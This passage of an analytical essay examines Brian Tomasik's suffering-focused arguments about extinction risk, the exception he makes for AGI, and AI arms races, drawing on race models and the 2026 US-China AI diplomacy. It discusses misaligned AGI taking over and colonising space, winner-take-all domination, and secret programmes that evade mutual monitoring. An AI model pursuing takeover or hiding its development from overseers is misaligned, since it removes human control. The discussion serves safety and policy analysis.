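(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

The first term is the harm from colonisation that a permanent halt would have prevented. The second is the gain from a gentler civilisation in the cases where people would have survived the war. Tomasik says he deliberately chose numbers that made the two terms cancel, though he found them plausible.

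The two terms don't treat colonisation in the same way, however. The second allows for only a 20% chance that it happens, while the first assumes that a civilisation saved from a permanent halt will certainly colonise space. Tomasik gives no reason for the difference. Earlier in the post he describes the cost as about 40% of the *increase* in the probability of colonisation, and if a rescued civilisation has the same 20% chance as any other, that increase is 0.004 × 0.2. The sum then favours prevention:

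(−0.4)(0.004)(0.2) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.00032 + 0.0016 = +0.00128

The calculation is more useful for finding *r*, the number of survivable disasters per terminal one at which prevention breaks even. In Tomasik's version, 0.4 = *r* × 0.05 × 0.2, so *r* is 40. If both terms include the 20% chance, 0.4 × 0.2 = *r* × 0.05 × 0.2, and *r* is only 8.

The 5% figure is also a problem. Tomasik defends it by supposing a 5% chance that nuclear war changes the future's score from −1 to −2, but this starts from a bad future rather than his average one, which scores −0.4. Five per cent of 0.4 is 0.02, and if we use 0.02, the second version breaks even at 20.

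### His change of mind

By the March update, Tomasik found his own argument less convincing. He worried that people working to prevent extinction might be causing astronomical amounts of suffering in expectation. Two days later, in *How to not support extinction-risk reduction*, Tomasik (2013) considered whether even introducing people to effective altruism might do harm, since some of them would go on to work against extinction. He thought it safer to look for allies among people who already did that work. The next day he put the probability that even negative utilitarians should support work against extinction at about 25–30%. In April, in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) still had "mixed feelings".

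His essay on catastrophes and compromise, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, was more hopeful, as he found it plausible that the damage disasters do to compromise outweighs their effect on the chance of colonisation. But on 20 July 2015 he added a note saying that he no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AGI. His main reason was that for some disasters, such as a malicious release of an engineered pathogen, the chance of killing everyone was not negligible compared with the chance of "merely causing mayhem and conflict".

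This claim is about *r*, which the table below estimates from the 2008 survey and the 2022 forecasts. Each estimate is the median chance of mass death minus the median chance of extinction, divided by the chance of extinction. Tomasik did not do this calculation, and the figures are too rough to be conclusive, but they show why biotechnology might have changed his mind.

| Disaster | Survivable disasters per extinction, 2008 survey | Survivable disasters per extinction, 2022 forecasts |
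|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 4 | 79 |
| Nuclear war | 9 | 53 |
| Natural pandemic | 99 | about 550 |

On the 2008 figures, which Tomasik had at the time, engineered pandemics fall short of every break-even point, nuclear war only just passes the lowest, and natural pandemics pass them all. On the 2022 forecasts, engineered pandemics pass easily and do better than nuclear war.

The forecasts don't show that Tomasik should change his mind back. An error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the chance of extinction would undo the 2022 result for engineered pandemics. The break-even points also depend on Tomasik's guess of a 5% effect for nuclear war, and a pandemic might do less to turn states against one another. Still, his note depends on a ratio that he never estimated, and that ratio differs by a factor of about 20 between the two sets of forecasts.

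### Why he makes an exception for AGI

Tomasik's objection to preventing extinction does not apply when the cause is AGI. An AGI that wiped out humanity would probably colonise space in pursuit of its own goals, so preventing this kind of extinction does little to make colonisation more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) similarly notes that futures without humans could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

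Even without that objection, suffering reducers should help only if they think a runaway AGI would cause more suffering than humans would. Tomasik argues that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might experiment on sentient creatures and build sentient robots to run its factories. He thinks some such AIs would cause much more suffering than an AI with humane goals, and others would cause less.

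Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that colonisers with human values would be preferable under nearly all moral views, and that pessimists about the future have an extra reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a long critique of their article, very tentatively suspects that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) treats advanced AI as both a possible source of such suffering and a possible remedy. For a strict negative utilitarian, the case for preventing extinction by AGI therefore depends on whether humans or a misaligned AI would cause more suffering, which nobody can judge with much confidence.

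### Who might colonise space if humans didn't

The calculation also assumes that without humans, space stays empty. Tomasik considers whether another species from Earth or aliens might colonise it instead. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he notes that evolution took about 400 million years to get from insects to humans, and that Earth may support life for another billion. Dolphins and their relatives already have large brains for their size, though it is hard to see how they would keep written records underwater. He guesses that there is about a 10% chance that another species would colonise space, and that it would probably be less compassionate than we are.

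Tomasik supposes that human colonisation of space would score −0.5 and alien colonisation −1. Human colonisation is then the lesser evil if the chance that aliens would otherwise take our region of space is above 50%. But humans might lose control to a rogue AI or to ruthless competition, and he scores those outcomes at −1 too. If the chance of that is 50%, colonisation from Earth averages −0.75, so the chance that aliens would otherwise take the region has to be above 75%, and he finds it hard to be that confident.

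Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this consideration should move pessimists considerably. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably owe something to human biology and culture, so anyone who expects human colonisation to go badly should expect other civilisations to do worse. DiGiovanni argues that if human colonisation is bad, human survival reduces suffering only when *x* > 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that someone else colonises space after human extinction and *x* is how many times worse their colonisation would be.

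Tomasik puts the chance of a successor species at 10%. Leaving aliens aside, the successors would then have to be more than ten times as bad as we are for human extinction to lead to more expected suffering than survival. DiGiovanni sees no good evidence for so large a gap. Humans are unusually prone to planned aggression for primates, and colonisers who set out millions of years later could reach less of the universe. Unless aliens are common, the possibility that others would replace us weakens the case against human survival but doesn't reverse it.

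### How much preventing catastrophes is worth

Brauner and Grosse-Holz share Tomasik's worry about what would follow a catastrophe. They roughly estimate that preventing global catastrophes has about 50% as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. If human survival is good, this adds a large benefit to the already large benefit of survival. For someone who thinks survival is bad, a benefit half as large would not outweigh the harm. The 50% figure may not hold under that person's values, though, because a crueller civilisation matters more to someone who counts only suffering.

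They also offer pessimists a more hopeful estimate of cosmic rescue, using figures they call wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings or things we would care about.
- If it does, future people will spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad there.
- They will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on aims opposed to them.

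On these figures, about 5% of all resources relieve suffering and 2.5% create it. DiGiovanni accepts the first two guesses but thinks the third should be 10 to 1 at most, because future people may increase suffering while trying to help, for instance by spreading life. With that ratio, about 4.5% of resources relieve suffering and 10% create it, so survival would make things worse. The two shares are equal at a ratio of about 21 to 1, and neither argument shows whether the true ratio is above or below that.

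Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree with Tomasik less than their title suggests. They conclude that, on the moral view most sceptical of preventing extinction, targeted work on extinction risks is probably "somewhat unexciting or neutral", apart from work on AI. They quote Lukas Gloor, who studies priorities for people most concerned with avoiding bad futures. Apart from work on AI alignment, Gloor also finds such work unpromising for these people, and thinks some of it may be harmful if it does nothing to improve the quality of the future.

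### The view that survival is good

Most people don't share the premise that makes human survival a bad outcome. They think it would be a terrible loss if there were no more people to love one another, make discoveries or enjoy their lives. The philosopher Toby Ord adds that extinction would destroy a legacy that earlier generations handed down to us. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to the philosopher Phil Torres's warnings about settling space. It accepts that planners should take s-risks seriously but warns that too much scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing.

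Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that space colonisation has positive expected value on most views that count happiness as well as suffering. They reason that most people report being fairly content, and that future people are much more likely to want what we value, or things we don't care about, than what we hate. They are less sure of this conclusion when they simply extend today's world into space. Their model gives a positive result if they weight animals by their number of neurons, but a negative one if they use the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

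DiGiovanni objects to letting happiness cancel suffering without limit. If we simply add up happiness and subtract suffering, a world full of people in perfect bliss can be worse than a world where an even larger population lives in agony, as long as the second world also has a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion.

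It is a strong reason to doubt that mild pleasures can make up for torture, but it doesn't show that happiness or human survival has no value. A person can give suffering special priority and still think the end of humanity would be a tragedy. If they give survival enough weight that colonisation has a positive expected value, the first term in Tomasik's sum changes sign, and both terms favour preventing catastrophes.

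### What Tomasik recommends

Ord has argued that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violence. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce denies this and replies that a consistent classical utilitarian would have to turn Ord into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. This reply shows that classical utilitarianism also has an ugly implication, but it does little to defend negative utilitarianism.

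Tomasik gives a more practical answer in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He writes that even if he became convinced that catastrophes made the far future better, he would still think people should never support them and should probably oppose them when doing so takes little effort. He reasons that too many others care deeply about preventing such disasters, and that acting against what they care about would be foolish and hostile. He also warns that suffering reducers could become a despised group, much as the Unabomber's attacks damaged the reputation of other critics of technology.

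These reasons are partly about reputation, but Tomasik's account of catastrophes also gives a reason not to help cause one even in secret. Anyone who did would most likely bring about the hostile AGI race that he most wants to avoid.

He doesn't extend his case for prevention to disaster shelters, space colonies and other ways of helping humanity recover. These don't prevent the fear and disorder that a catastrophe brings, but they make survivors more likely to eventually colonise space. In his calculation, a shelter turns a terminal disaster into a survivable one, which adds harm and brings no benefit. He also suspects that people with shelters might take greater risks. He allows for rare exceptions where a recovery measure would keep society stable after a smaller disaster.

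Since others value survival so much, the two sides might do better to stop working against each other. On Felicifia, the user Arepo suggested that each side shift equal resources from opposing the other to a project both approve of. Tomasik liked the idea but asked how anyone could check what each side would otherwise have spent. Another user proposed open accounts and public donations to an agreed charity, which Tomasik thought could plausibly work. But no one can tell from open accounts what a donor would have done without the deal, so private information is an obstacle here, much as it is in Fearon's account of war.

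The projects Tomasik favours instead include promoting suffering-focused ethics and studying how to reduce the suffering of wild animals and future minds. In March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate on preventing extinction versus improving the future. Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, included a sample question about whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. In the debate's *Discussion Thread*, one commenter prioritised the welfare of future beings because there could be so many of them, while another doubted that anyone could do much to improve their lives.

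Promoting suffering-focused ethics would not win that kind of support, since people who value survival have reason to resist it. Cooperation on AGI is more promising, because a reckless race would hurt both people who hope to settle the galaxy and people who dread it. Tomasik thinks working directly on such cooperation is better than preventing catastrophes, since it depends on fewer uncertain steps.

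## AI arms races and the case for international cooperation

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik's main essay on this subject, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives his reasons for expecting governments to take control of AGI. He thought the US military would at some point confiscate a project from a company like Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. The Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, suggested to him that the US government can make technical breakthroughs when it really tries. He allows for three exceptions: AI might improve so suddenly that no government saw it coming, developers might hide their work, or they might move to a country where nobody could take it from them.

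Tomasik thought an AI race between the United States and China was a reasonable possibility. He feared that any AI arms race would bring haste and narrow values, and that hostility between the two countries would also make both more inclined to use AI as a weapon. Some AI researchers hoped to build an AGI that did what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. Tomasik accepted that such an AI might eventually take Chinese values into account even if it started only from American wishes. He worried more about cruder ways of choosing an AI's values, such as ordinary democratic decisions within the winning country.

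The effect of secrecy is less clear. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik points out that they would not share what they learned about building it either, which would slow everyone down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that a race would leave less time for safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to do that research together.

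### How competing teams trade safety for speed

Tomasik relies on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

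Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

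*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, while a larger *µ* lowers it because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the model's formulas to *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
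|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. This seems to count against Tomasik's hope that transparency between governments would help. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, he repeats a suggestion by the physicist Leó Szilárd that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't planning a surprise attack.

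However, developers who constantly test their own models can't stay ignorant of their own capabilities, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. In the model, whether openness reduces risk depends on *µ*. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, openness lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when *µ* is 1, but raises it from 19% to 23% when *µ* is 2.

In the model, each team also chooses only once and can't respond to what its rivals do, which leaves out the main reason for wanting transparency. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and if AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, self-interest alone can hold them back. In between, they may do either, and each firm's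 threat to race if the other does can keep both from racing.

That threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that can hide its progress for a year can then gain a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside companies to shorten this delay. Tomasik likewise wants transparency in order to enforce agreements. Even Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

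Openness therefore seems more likely to help when there is an agreement to verify. Without one, the trailing side may only learn how far behind it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind.

### Two governments or many companies

Tomasik's essay is now on the Center on Long-Term Risk website. He also posted it on LessWrong, where he argued that a race between governments might be better than a "Wild West" of private groups. Two states can negotiate treaties and expect to deal with each other again, which is much harder for a dozen companies. The model's results support his view: going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 80% to 50% when enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*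 (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

One commenter replied that governments have "some really scary terminal values", meaning things they want for their own sake. A safer race would do little for people or animals the winner doesn't care about.

Secrecy is a harder problem. James Miller posted a scenario from his book *Singularity Rising* in which a US president considers offering China mutual monitoring. The president then realises that each side would build a fake programme for the other to watch, while its real one, with perhaps only twenty software engineers, continued in secret. Today's leading models need large data centres, which are easier to find than twenty engineers. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) expect that better algorithms and hardware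 will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing AI beyond its current frontier.

Another commenter asked why anyone would race if a badly built AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. Tomasik answered with an example in which winning is worth 4, a rival's victory 2 and everyone's death 0. Two careful, evenly matched sides each expect 3. If one side cuts corners, it raises its chance of winning to 70% but creates a 10% risk of killing everyone. It then expects 0.9 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2) = 3.06, which is more than 3, so it cuts corners. If both sides do this, neither gains an advantage, and each expects at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

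### Whether the winner could dominate

A sceptic on LessWrong pointed out that the first search engine did not take over the world, and that latecomers often beat pioneers. Someone replied that the first hominid species to reach human-level intelligence did take over, and that people could run a human-level AGI fast enough to keep its lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give better reasons for doubt. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it could cause catastrophes. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. A country that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing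 by racing.

This conclusion depends on lowering the 4 all the way to 3, because at 3.1 racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. Even at 3, racing scores higher against a rival who is certain to race, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about that case because human extinction might be much worse than losing. Their stronger point is that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

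The political scientist Fearon, whose account of war Tomasik's argument depends on, also doubts that AGI would let one country dominate others. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal or block every missile. The defender could use decoys and isolate its control systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a country might attack a rival's AGI project out of unfounded fear.

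If Fearon is right, Tomasik is wrong that the first builder could take over the world, at least where its rivals have nuclear weapons. But this would make compromise easier in one way, because promises made during the race would be more credible. A loser that kept its weapons could still punish a winner for breaking a bargain.

The collection's contributors also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Tomasik's argument fits Brundage's view better, though Tomasik shares Kreps's hope for openness.

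### Possible remedies

Tomasik's remedies include better verification, stronger treaties, more trade, less nationalism and, in the long run, a world government. He draws on the political scientist Robert Keohane's idea that countries cooperate more when they have clear rules with monitoring and penalties, institutions that make each new deal easier, and assurance that they will keep dealing with one another. Trade might also make people friendlier. He gives the example of farmers in Utah who sell alfalfa to China and now see it as a customer instead of an enemy. He acknowledges the historian Margaret MacMillan's point that growing trade did not prevent the First World War, but guesses that trade increases tolerance in the long run.

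Tomasik observes that Americans and Chinese would have no reason to race if neither cared which country won. But people can have reasons other than nationalism to care, since a democracy and a dictatorship might use AGI very differently. A world government would end races between states, but if it became tyrannical, no other state could stop it. Suffering reducers may also be ambivalent about strong government because, as he notes, it would probably make space colonisation more likely.

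Tomasik takes pessimists about arms control seriously. Ted Greenwood wrote in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had stopped the United States from making a technological change that it wanted and was able to make at the time. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a global agreement on AI weapons would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and that international institutions could not verify it. Tomasik mentions the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes, but they are imperfect precedents. One LessWrong commenter thought that countries had avoided chemical weapons partly because they don't work very well, whereas AGI would be extremely useful.

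Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, explain that inspection would be so difficult because military and civilian AI are closely connected, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by using different hardware. This might work for drones, but a civilian AGI could be as dangerous as a military one.

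Hendrycks and colleagues propose another approach, in which countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow a race for a while. But deterrence also depends on good information, and they worry that a government could fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a powerful AI there.

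### Whether talking about a race could start one

A friend warned Tomasik that writing about an AI arms race might lead governments to start one sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers had found some support for this worry at the West Point military academy. Cadets and staff there thought the US government would not respond to AI's risks by holding it back, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

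Tomasik thought it was still better to discuss the danger. Films had already made super-powerful AI familiar, and governments could not design ways to verify an agreement about a technology they didn't understand. If they learned of the problem decades in advance, they could try negotiating without losing much ground. Before posting the essay on LessWrong, he had two private conversations about whether he should. If discussing AI races turned out to be too dangerous, he wrote, people could promote international cooperation without citing them as a reason.

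Tomasik was right that the idea would be hard to contain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a 2024 report in which a US government commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. But after more than a decade of warnings, the United States and China have no treaty limiting AGI, so early discussion has helped less than he hoped.

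### What a year of work on cooperation might achieve

In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik makes a Fermi estimate by multiplying a chain of rough guesses. He deliberately uses low numbers, and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Factor | Guess |
|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI for a few centuries | 40% |
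| People develop strong AI in that time | 20% |
| The AI has human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations compete to build the AI | 10% |
| A worldwide effort could turn the competition into compromise | 10% |
| One year of one person's work, as a share of that effort | 1 in 10 billion |
| Reduction in future suffering from compromise | 1 in 1,000 |
| The difference between the nations' policies would be permanent | 10% |
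| Allowance for efforts that backfire (65% − 35%) | 0.3 |
| **Product** | **6 × 10⁻²¹** |

The worldwide effort would employ 50 million people for 200 years. Tomasik gets the reduction of 1 in 1,000 by supposing that future suffering would be *X* if one superpower won and 1.02*X* if the other did, for an average of 1.01*X*, and that a compromise would lower it to 1.009*X*.

He then estimates how much suffering is at stake. Bostrom calculated that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10⁴⁸ years of human experience. Tomasik multiplies this by 10⁻⁵ for the share that is suffering, 10⁻⁸ for the chance that colonisation on this scale happens, and 10⁻¹⁰ because it seems so unlikely that people today could influence so vast a future. That leaves 10²⁵ years of suffering, so a year of work prevents:

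6 × 10⁻²¹ × 10²⁵ = 60,000 years of suffering

At $150,000 for a year of work, the estimate of 60,000 years comes to about 150 days of suffering per dollar. But changing the last discount from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ raises the estimate to 6 billion years, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two discounts. By comparison, raising the chance of a race between nations from 10% to 50% only multiplies the estimate by five.

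The allowance for backfiring matters even more because it can make the estimate negative. Tomasik gives the example of activists whose changes to nuclear policy upset deterrence and make conflict worse. If efforts to help had a 45% chance of working and a 55% chance of doing equal harm, a year of work would cause 20,000 years of suffering. The estimate is therefore not really a lower bound, even though he chose low numbers for the other factors.

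Tomasik doesn't trust the estimate much. It considers only one specific scenario among the many ways the future could go, and if physics allowed infinite computation, every second of work would have infinite value. He also notes that a bigger future raises the stakes of every project that shapes it, so its size doesn't show which project is best. He puts more weight on the fact that nearly everyone wants more cooperation, and on the hope that cooperation will leave our descendants better able to deal with unforeseen problems.

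Tomasik preferred direct work on cooperation to preventing catastrophes because it involved fewer uncertain steps, not because of this estimate. If a disaster raises the chance of a race by 5 percentage points, preventing it does a twentieth as much to avert races as stopping one that was otherwise certain. Preventing the disaster could still be the better use of effort, because stopping a race between great powers could easily be more than twenty times as hard. Tomasik also suspected that technical research on making advanced AI safe, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, was worth more than work on cooperation.

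### The race and the talks by December 2026

Private companies still build the leading AI systems, although Tomasik expected governments to take over AGI development. The US government is increasingly involved, however. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). That month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them have since agreed to hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The current race has elements of both kinds that Tomasik compared,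 a race between states and a race between companies.

Tomasik was right about the rivalry between the United States and China, though the two governments are talking. Xinhua reported that they agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and ABC News reported that they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). An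 incident channel could help to contain an accident, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is developing AI.

Some of the pressure for better tools comes from within the industry. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 people signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).
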